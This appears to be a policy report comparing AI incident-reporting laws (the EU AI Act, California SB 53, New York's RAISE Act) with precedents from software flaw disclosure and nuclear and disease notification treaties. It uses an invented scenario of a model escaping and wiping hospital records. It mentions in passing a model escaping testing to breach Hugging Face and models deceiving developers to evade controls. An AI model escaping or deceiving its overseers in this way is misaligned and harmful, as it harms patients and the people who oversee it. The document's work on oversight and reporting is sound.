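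The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls only the other model "pre-release", which implies that Sol was already out. If Europeans could use it by then, OpenAI was no longer testing it "prior to" placing it on the market. The guidelines treat later versions that a developer makes from the same large training run as part of the same model, which weakens a possible defence that OpenAI never sold the version with reduced refusals. The Act also requires developers of models already on the market to assess risks that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may pursue a failure to do so. If the Commission bases its case on the released model, it can avoid arguing over whether an escape counts as a launch.

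### California, New York and other places

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

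Unlike the EU's rules, California's apply whether or not the developer has released the model. The state's report form even asks whether the incident involved internal use. But the harm has to be severe. The law covers the following events:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
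- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. California said it did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state therefore had no legal right to be told about the breach, even though OpenAI is based there and called the event unprecedented. EU law would cover a breach of that size, but perhaps not this one, because the model was an unreleased prototype.

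OpenAI had opposed the California law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state published recommendations to widen incident reporting and create a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are proposals, so the old thresholds still apply.

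California's law also requires something closer to an early warning. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If the company in the Brazilian example concluded in its first week that its model could cause a catastrophe, its next summary should say so. But a quarterly summary could easily come too late, since there are only eight weeks between discovery and release.

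New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but the act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state rules on frontier AI, and a presidential order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself. KPMG considered the outcome unclear in August, and no federal statute appears to have displaced any of the three laws since. California's law also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

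Other countries demand less. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. It sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. China's 48-hour rule covers software flaws. Britain has no comparable duty yet, and one would have applied to its government in July only if it also covered government testers. The American and European laws place the duty on developers, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report AISI's accident, provided that someone told them about it.

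### One invented incident under each law

Suppose it is February 2027 and New York's law is in force. The Californian company is testing its unreleased model when the model escapes and gets into the Dutch firm's network. From there it wipes patient records at one hospital in Rotterdam and two in Recife, Brazil. A patient in Rotterdam receives a drug she is allergic to and becomes seriously ill. On a Monday, the company's engineers read the logs and realise what has happened. Doctors in Recife are still treating patients without their records.

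| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious harm to health, if the Act covers the model | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of hospitals, cyberattack, harm to health | The same | 2 days if the disruption is irreversible, 5 for the attack, 15 for the illness | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, company's response |
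| California, imminent danger | Recife's patients are still at risk | An appropriate authority, such as police | 24 hours | No set form |
| California, ordinary report | Loss of control causing injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Date, why the incident qualifies, plain description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York | Loss of control causing injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Date, why the incident qualifies, plain description |
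| South Korea | None for a single incident | Science ministry | None for a single incident | Results of risk management |

The company would have to warn somebody by Tuesday, New York by Thursday and, if the Act applies, Brussels by Saturday. The two-day deadline is awkward because it depends on whether the hospitals have lost the records for good, and they may still be searching their backups on Wednesday. A careful company would report anyway. California's ordinary report is due last, ten days after the one to Brussels, although the company operates there.

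Small changes to the scenario would change what must be reported and when. If the Dutch patient had not been harmed and Recife's doctors had managed without injuring anyone, California and New York would require no report for loss of control. Only the EU could then require one, and only if the Act covered an unreleased model. If the patient had died, the Code would allow 10 days instead of 15 to report the harm to her, but the company would already have reported the attack.

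Nothing in the table's six rows clearly requires the company to tell Brazil. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, because it requires the company to tell an authority that is "appropriate" given the nature of the incident and does not limit this to American authorities. The company could probably satisfy the rule by calling the FBI, even though the health ministry in Brasília might well be the most appropriate authority for patients in Recife.

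The Brazilian government would probably hear first from the hospitals, which have about three working days to report a serious breach of patient data to the country's data protection authority. The Rotterdam hospital has 72 hours under the EU's equivalent law. These reports would describe missing records, and the hospitals might not know that an AI model was responsible. Even Hugging Face, an AI company with its own security team, needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent had broken in.

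### Duplication and conflict

Most of the overlap in the table is duplication. Three authorities ask when the incident happened, what the model did and who was hurt, on different forms and with different deadlines. This is a nuisance for a company during an emergency, but one good memorandum would contain most of the information they require. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard among the American states, which here would mean preparing every report within 72 hours.

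The deadlines also start at slightly different moments. California's runs from when the company discovers the incident, and the Code's from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company could spend days deciding whether an odd log entry amounts to either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines lead to premature reports if regulators expect a full analysis of the causes. This criticism is fair for some reporting rules but weak against the Code, under which the company reports the basic facts first and can finish the analysis later.

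A company that tells EU regulators it lost control of a model may also have that admission used against it in an American lawsuit. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that briefing an official does not trigger a legal duty. This would encourage frank conversations, but developers would also benefit if it let them describe a serious incident as voluntary sharing. The separation is safe only if the duty depends on what happened, regardless of what the company calls the conversation.

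Cases where one law requires what another forbids are much rarer. The clearest example almost happened in June 2026. While the US ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was in force, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let the AI Office's staff use either model. If the Commission had used its powers to demand access during the ban, Anthropic could not have obeyed both the Commission and US law without that licence. But the ban ended on 30 June, before those powers began on 2 August. An incident report would have been much less of a problem, since export law is unlikely to cover a plain description of what happened.

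Official secrets could cause a second conflict. American agencies sometimes test models in classified settings, and a developer could not lawfully include what it learned there in a report to Brussels. It could still report what it had learned from its own logs, so the conflict would be limited to the government's findings, though those might be the most alarming.

Chinese developers may face the most direct conflict. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese company whose model caused harm in Europe would need Beijing's permission before handing over its logs, and the Code's deadlines don't include extra time for getting it.

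California's law avoids some of these problems because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, or where federal law displaces it. The AI Act has no similar exception for the secrecy laws of other countries. A company facing conflicting EU and US requirements could ask for a licence, negotiate a narrower request or take its model off the European market.

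### What the recipients may pass abroad

An authority that receives a report could then warn other governments. Within the EU this is fairly simple, since the AI Office can exchange confidential information with the authorities of all 27 member states. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU "where necessary", if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

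This clause has two drawbacks in an emergency. The arrangement has to exist already, and the Act names no country that has one. Brazil could not negotiate one while the records in Recife are missing. The clause also refers to "regulatory authorities", and it is doubtful whether AISI and CAISI qualify, because they do research and testing and cannot order a developer to do anything. Brazil's data protection authority could more easily show that it is a regulator.

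Another paragraph of the same article may help more, because it says the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could reasonably read this as permission to tell Brazil that a model had attacked hospitals through a particular firm's software, while withholding the company's trade secrets, but the Act does not require it to give that warning.

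California's law is narrower. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not include foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, which is far too slow for a warning. Brazil's best chance of being warned is for California to tell the federal government and for a federal official to decide to pass the warning on. New York's law creates no channel to foreign governments either.

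The most direct way to warn Brasília is still a message from the company. None of these reporting laws forbids the company from sending Brasília the same plain description it must write for California, and by Thursday it would already have written most of that description for New York.

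## Software flaws: Meltdown, Log4j and laws on who hears first

Software companies have faced a version of this problem for decades, because a flaw in a widely used product can endanger systems in every country. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details are published once users can install it. Everyone involved observes an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret until an agreed date.

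Without a publication date, a maker might leave a flaw unrepaired indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in many companies' products, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes, as Intel (2018) explained in a letter to a US House committee.

Governments have no fixed place in this sequence. The US Department of Homeland Security often hears about flaws before the public does, and advises everyone else on how to deal with them. But intelligence services use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign systems, so a company that tells a government about a flaw may be helping a defender, an attacker or both. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether its agencies should disclose a flaw or keep it secret, which Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes as generally favouring disclosure.

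### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of almost all modern processors. They let a malicious program read data in memory that it should not have been able to reach. The flaws were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same machines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Project Zero tells Intel and other makers |
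| Following months | A core group prepares repairs, then Intel tells selected customers in confidence |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a British news site, reports the story |
| 3 January 2018 | Google publishes the flaws, and the US government's computer emergency team learns of them |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned date of publication |

The selected customers included two Chinese companies, the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that a Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known early. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security found out from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known either. Of the companies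 the Senate committee questioned, only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk.

Intel told Congress that before the leak it had informed only companies that could help protect users. Because Intel makes components, it needed computer makers and cloud providers to test the fixes and deliver them to customers. Intel argued that telling the operators of power stations or hospitals earlier would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. It had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the news came out first.

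Most of this reasonably justifies telling only a small group. Lenovo and Alibaba had fixes to install, and the Department of Homeland Security could not redesign a processor. The plan for telling governments is harder to defend, because Intel still had not told the American emergency team on 3 January. The team would have had less than a week's notice of flaws that Intel had known about for more than six months.

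More notice would probably have helped the emergency team, which at first directed people to an advisory that said only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told them to install the repairs instead. Even a government that cannot write a repair can give millions of people good or bad advice about it. Short notice also hurt smaller companies. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, was still testing a repair on 19 January, and the technology chief of a competitor, Joyent, complained that others had had "a six-month head start".

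There is no evidence that anyone in China misused the information. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo cited its confidentiality agreement. If Williams was right, the Chinese government found out before the American government because of whom Intel chose to tell, although Intel had told neither government.

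Witnesses at the Senate hearing in July 2018 saw no good way to coordinate a major repair without China's government finding out, because too many of the companies that had to do the work were Chinese, according to i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*. Senator Maggie Hassan suggested a simpler remedy: requiring the federal government's equipment suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly. This would have informed the US government too, but it would not have kept the information from China's government.

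### Log4j

Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other products, often without customers knowing. In late 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba found that an attacker could take over a system just by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

On 24 November the engineer followed normal practice and emailed a description of the flaw and a working demonstration to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many organisations used the software, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry. Apache's volunteers prepared the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and posted a draft version on 6 December.

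Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which released the official fix on 10 December. The Board thought that BoundaryX might have worked out the flaw from the draft fix, but could not confirm it. Work on fixes may also have revealed the Meltdown flaw. Outside experts had noticed that operating system makers were preparing unusual fixes, according to SecurityWeek.

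Within five days, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. But as of July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology first heard about the flaw on 9 December from somebody other than Alibaba, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, according to the Chinese government. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba's cloud business as a partner in sharing threat intelligence for six months, because it had not reported the flaw immediately (South China Morning Post).

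It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the law. The reporting deadline in the Chinese rule applies to flaws in a company's own products, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The Board reasoned that the deadline could still have covered Alibaba's products that contained Log4j, in which case Alibaba had until 26 November to report the flaw. The Board found no official public explanation of the penalty, and the Chinese government did not answer when the Board asked about one.

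If Alibaba had met that deadline, the ministry would have known about the flaw two weeks before the public had a fix. The suspension was a mild punishment, but other Chinese companies could see the reason for it. The Board feared that the suspension would deter researchers from reporting flaws to foreign software makers in the normal way, which in this case had benefited everyone who used Log4j.

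### China's 2021 rule

The rule had been in force for less than three months when the engineer wrote to Apache. Three Chinese authorities issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). It requires companies to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it, whether or not a fix exists. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes this duty as current law.

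Researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is or publish code that demonstrates an attack, according to *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso's (2023) study of the rule for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's maker (Hi-Network's *China's new vulnerability disclosure rules go into effect*). The exception means the engineer's email to Apache was probably lawful, but an email to the American or Brazilian government would not have been.

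Some of this resembles good practice anywhere, since publishing an attack before the flaw is fixed puts users in danger. Unusually, the state collects every flaw while attackers can still exploit it.

Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports from the industry ministry, which must share them with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency centre. The centre passes flaw data to partners including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a Chinese military contractor with links to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

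It is harder to establish what the recipients do with the reports. The emergency centre's public database used to list a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it listed ten. Cary and Del Rosso doubt that a new practice of waiting for repairs before publishing would fully explain the drop, because the flaws should then have appeared once the makers had repaired them. They suspect that the ministry is not telling some makers about flaws in their products. One foreign company that obeyed the rule told them that it received no reports in return, and that reports from researchers in China had fallen sharply.

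Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more flaws that were previously unknown. It thought the rule was a likely cause, but had less than a year of data. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes more firmly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws that companies submit to the government.

The evidence is older and better for a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that by 2023, 151 companies were supplying that database with at least 1,955 flaws a year as a condition of partnership.

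This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence can see the compulsory reports and has probably used such information before, though it does not trace any particular flaw from a report to an attack. A foreign company deciding what to tell a Chinese partner would be unwise to demand more proof.

The rule may also improve China's defences. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso still advise the United States against copying the rule. Makers fixed flaws in an average of nine days in 2018 and 2019, which left a government little time to do anything useful. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract foreign spies.

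### Microsoft's restriction

In 2025 Chinese companies lost some of their own early warnings because of the rule. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws in its products before it publishes the fixes, so that their software can block attacks sooner. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it. That July, hackers attacked many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the details.

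Microsoft then restricted access for companies in "countries where they’re required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Instead of code that demonstrates an attack, these companies now receive a general written description, and only when Microsoft releases the fix (Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*). Microsoft did not publicly establish that a Chinese member had leaked anything, but it did not need to, because a member that obeyed Chinese law could have been a risk without leaking.

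### The European duty to report

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to tell governments about flaws, wherever the makers are based. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily until then.

A maker must report a flaw in its product when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA at the same time, through a single online platform. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out three stages:

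- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a repair becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident

The national team then passes the report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases it can delay this on security grounds, according to the European Commission.

The EU's first deadline is shorter than China's, but the EU requires reports of far fewer flaws. Applying both laws to Meltdown and Log4j shows the difference, assuming that China's rule covers components made by others.

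| Flaw | When China's ministry would have heard | When EU authorities would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre | Within 48 hours of Lenovo or Alibaba learning of them | No report due, since nobody knew of any attacks |
| Log4j | By 26 November 2021 | About 10 December 2021, a day after reports of attacks |

Under the European approach, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw by the time a report is due, so governments have less time to prepare and spies gain less from the reports. Other attackers may not know about the flaw yet, which still gives them a reason to break into the reporting platform. Cary and Del Rosso's worry about a central store therefore applies to the platform too.

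The duty also stops at the EU's borders. If criminals used a flaw in the Dutch firm's hospital records software, the Dutch response team and ENISA would hear within a day, and other European teams soon after. The Act gives no comparable warning to the hospitals in Brazil that run the same software.

### What carries over to AI

In May 2026, 35 members of Congress from both parties asked the White House's National Cyber Director to extend this kind of system to AI. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they requested rules for deciding what to publish, what to share only with affected companies or vetted defenders, and what to keep in restricted government channels. The rules would cover test results on a model's capabilities as well as ordinary flaws. They also asked officials to identify laws and contracts that prevent timely sharing. They did not propose a channel for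 telling other governments.

Several practices from coordinated disclosure would work for warnings about AI capabilities. A developer can agree a date when confidentiality ends, and can give some recipients more detail than others, as Microsoft now does. It can also ask what a recipient's law would require it to do with the information. That question applies beyond China. An American agency that does both cyber defence and offence may have no duty to collect software flaws from every company, but an ally could reasonably ask what it does with the ones it receives.

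Flaws found by AI are already straining the practice. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found with the model were still unrepaired, according to the letter. Embargoes work when makers can repair flaws roughly as fast as people report them. When thousands of reports arrive together, either the embargo lasts much longer or the details come out before the flaws are repaired.

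A dangerous AI capability is harder to handle than a software flaw, because there may be no way to fix it and no single developer who controls it. Apache could correct a few lines of Log4j, and anyone who installed the new version was safe from that flaw. An AI developer controls only its own model, and another developer's model may have the same capability within months.

An ordinary embargo gives the maker time to repair the flaw, but when there is no repair to wait for, silence uses up time that defenders could have spent preparing. Suppose a developer finished a dangerous model, withheld it and kept quiet for Project Zero's 90 days. If open-weight models caught up in four to seven months, the gap that AISI measured, defenders would have lost between two-fifths and three-quarters of their time to prepare.

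Much of the protection against an AI model that can keep finding new ways into computer systems comes from what hospitals do themselves, so Intel's reason for leaving out governments and hospitals also fails here. Intel left them out because they could not help repair a processor, so telling them early added risk for little gain.

Dangerous AI capabilities also lack an independent finder with the power to publish. Project Zero could tell Intel that it would publish the flaws on a set date, whether or not Intel was ready. The finder of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is usually the developer itself, or an institute that could lose access to the next model if it set such a date.

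## Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks: treaties that oblige states to warn each other

A government cannot hide a large nuclear accident for long, because the wind carries radioactive material to other countries' detectors. Europe learned this way that a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm, according to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found unusually high readings at monitoring stations across the country. The Soviet government made its first brief announcement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

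Other countries could have used those days to hand out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best when taken before or soon after exposure, and to keep cows off the grass before the fallout arrived. Instead, Polish mothers were soon fighting over iodine for their children. The Soviet authorities were also slow to protect their own people, and took about a week to evacuate some of the 84,000 who had to leave the area around the plant.

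In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued voluntary guidelines for governments on such an accident, because its members expected a binding treaty to take longer. After Chernobyl, they negotiated a treaty in four months, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

### What the nuclear convention requires

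The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted on 26 September 1986, puts the duty to warn on the state responsible for the plant or activity, even if a private company runs it. According to Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could matter for safety in another country.

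A state therefore cannot wait until it is certain of a release. But the convention does not set a radiation level at which a release becomes significant, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it is.

A state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA. The first notice covers only what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send whatever else it knows, such as the likely cause, the size and height of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, and send updates as the emergency develops. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

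The IAEA passes the notice to its members, the convention's parties and any other state in danger. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

The convention has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The United States, Russia, China and Brazil all belong, so the duty to warn applies between rivals as well as allies. If dangerous fallout from an American reactor could reach Brazil, the US government would have to warn the Brazilian government.

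The convention does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers would not accept international rules for their arsenals. Article 3 lets states report such accidents voluntarily. Berthold Moser, who analyses the text in the collection, calls the lack of a duty "a regrettable omission". India called the convention defective because of this omission, but ratified it because the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to report all accidents, according to its declaration in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Britain repeated its promise in writing when it ratified.

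### Fukushima and two Russian cases

After the earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011, the IAEA's own seismic centre alerted its emergency staff within an hour, and they reached the Japanese regulator 39 minutes later. The IAEA posted its first message to other governments on a secure website two hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake (IAEA, 2011). Japan supplied its information about the Fukushima plant under Article 3 of the convention, which is voluntary. This made little practical difference, because the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the convention. Thirty-seven other countries later sent radiation measurements, so nobody had to rely on Japan's figures alone.

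Measurements from outside were less effective in autumn 2017, when stations in many European countries detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium-106. European regulators traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. Russia's weather service had measured 986 times the usual level near the Mayak nuclear facility in the southern Urals, but Russia denied any incident at its nuclear sites, as *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports. An international commission met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source, and the European regulators did not get permission to take measurements on site.

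Even if there was an accident, Russia may not have broken the convention. The amounts of radioactive material that reached other countries were small, and Russia could argue that they did not matter for safety there.

In August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), when the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the site was not for peaceful use. A Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm that the weapon was a nuclear-propelled missile.

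This argument is weak if the missile contained a reactor. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Moser reads it as applying to both military and civil reactors. Russia's other argument, that radiation in the region was at its natural level, would be a better defence if it were true. But some Russian stations in the global network that detects nuclear tests stopped transmitting two days after the explosion, and five of the seven had stopped by 13 August. Russia blamed communication problems.

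A country that gets no warning has little recourse. The convention allows disputes to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but parties can opt out of both, and the United States, Russia, China and France have.

### The rules for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the equivalent for outbreaks. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, and they now cover health emergencies of any kind, so a country may have to report an outbreak before anyone knows what is causing it. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

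- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. This period starts when officials have assessed the event, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, so a slow assessment delays the notice. The Regulations separately call for countries to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. British officials can also discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with the WHO before a laboratory confirms it, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

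The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or the press. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country will not cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what is publicly known with other governments. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found online reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. They asked China for information the next day, without having to wait for a formal notification, and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

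In June 2024, governments agreed on amendments that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments keep the 24-hour limit and add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". They also create a committee that helps countries carry out the rules but has no power to punish them.

Amendments to the Regulations bind every country that does not object in time. Several objected, including the United States and Italy, and the United States then left the WHO in January 2026. WHO (2024) set a later deadline, 19 March 2026, for Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia because they had earlier rejected a shorter timetable for amendments. Rejecting the amendments does not free a country from the older version, which already contained the four questions and the 24-hour limit.

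### South Africa and the Omicron variant

In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa found a coronavirus variant with an unusually large number of mutations. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States announced restrictions on eight southern African countries the same day. EU members also agreed to restrict travel from the region.

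The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The travel bans hit its tourist industry just before the summer season. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights would delay deliveries of the chemicals they needed to keep sequencing the virus.

The governments that imposed the bans reasonably wanted to slow the variant's spread. They did not yet know how severe the disease was or how well vaccines worked against it, and even a short delay would let them give more people booster doses. But the variant was already in the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. Dutch scientists found it in samples taken there on 19 and 23 November. Flights from the Netherlands did not face the same bans. Britain took the African countries off its restricted list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the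 end of the month.

The Regulations are supposed to prevent this. A country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and seriously disrupts travel must give the WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, and should not restrict travel more than it needs to. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but cannot make it lift the ban or compensate anybody, so South Africa was left with the losses even though its warning helped everyone else. The next country to find a variant might reasonably delay its report by a week and say it was still assessing the evidence.

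### How far the comparison with AI holds

An unreleased AI model in California may sit on the company's servers for months without affecting anything outside, so no detector in Sweden can reveal what it can do. Outsiders can sometimes infer a capability from a leak, as they did with Mythos Preview, or from an attack. Even then they may not know whose model it is, as Hugging Face found. Governments have a reason to disclose a nuclear accident first because they expect their neighbours to notice the fallout. An AI developer that keeps quiet is much more likely to go undetected, especially if it withdraws the model.

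Location also matters less for AI. Scientists can use the wind to predict where fallout will go, and can watch the places an infected traveller has visited. But a criminal anywhere can use a model to attack a hospital in any country, so the phrase "states which are or may be physically affected" would cover nearly every country. A list of who uses the vulnerable software would be more useful. In the invented Brazilian example, that software is the Dutch firm's records system.

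Warnings about AI may also reveal more commercially valuable information than warnings about nuclear accidents or outbreaks, but the difference is smaller than it seems. A leaked test method may help a rival AI company, while news of a reactor accident does not help anyone build reactors. But outbreaks can also produce valuable information. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. It had far less reason to withhold the fact that people were ill. Similarly, an AI developer can report that its model can break into hospital computer systems without revealing its test methods.

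A capability warning also concerns a danger that exists before any accident. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a notice that a reactor is badly designed. Moser regards the Chernobyl reactor's design as extremely risky, but the notification convention would not have required the Soviet Union to tell anyone about it before the accident.

Governments dealt with reactor safety in a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Under it, countries report on the safety of their plants every three years and question one another about the reports, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. A three-year reporting cycle suits plants that run for decades, but an AI company may release and replace several generations of models in that time.

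General international law might require a warning even without a treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships, because Albania must have known about a minefield in its waters and had not warned them. Malone cites the case as support for a wider duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states. A government that knows a model on its territory can break into Brazilian hospitals is in a somewhat similar position. But Brazil would find it hard to win such a case, because the model does no harm until somebody uses it for an attack, whereas the mines lay directly in the ships' path.

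### What an AI agreement could keep

Permanent contact points would work almost unchanged for AI warnings. A developer or institute with an urgent warning for Brazil should not have to work out which ministry to call. Governments could set up a list of contacts without agreeing on what counts as dangerous, and could test it with exercises, as the IAEA does.

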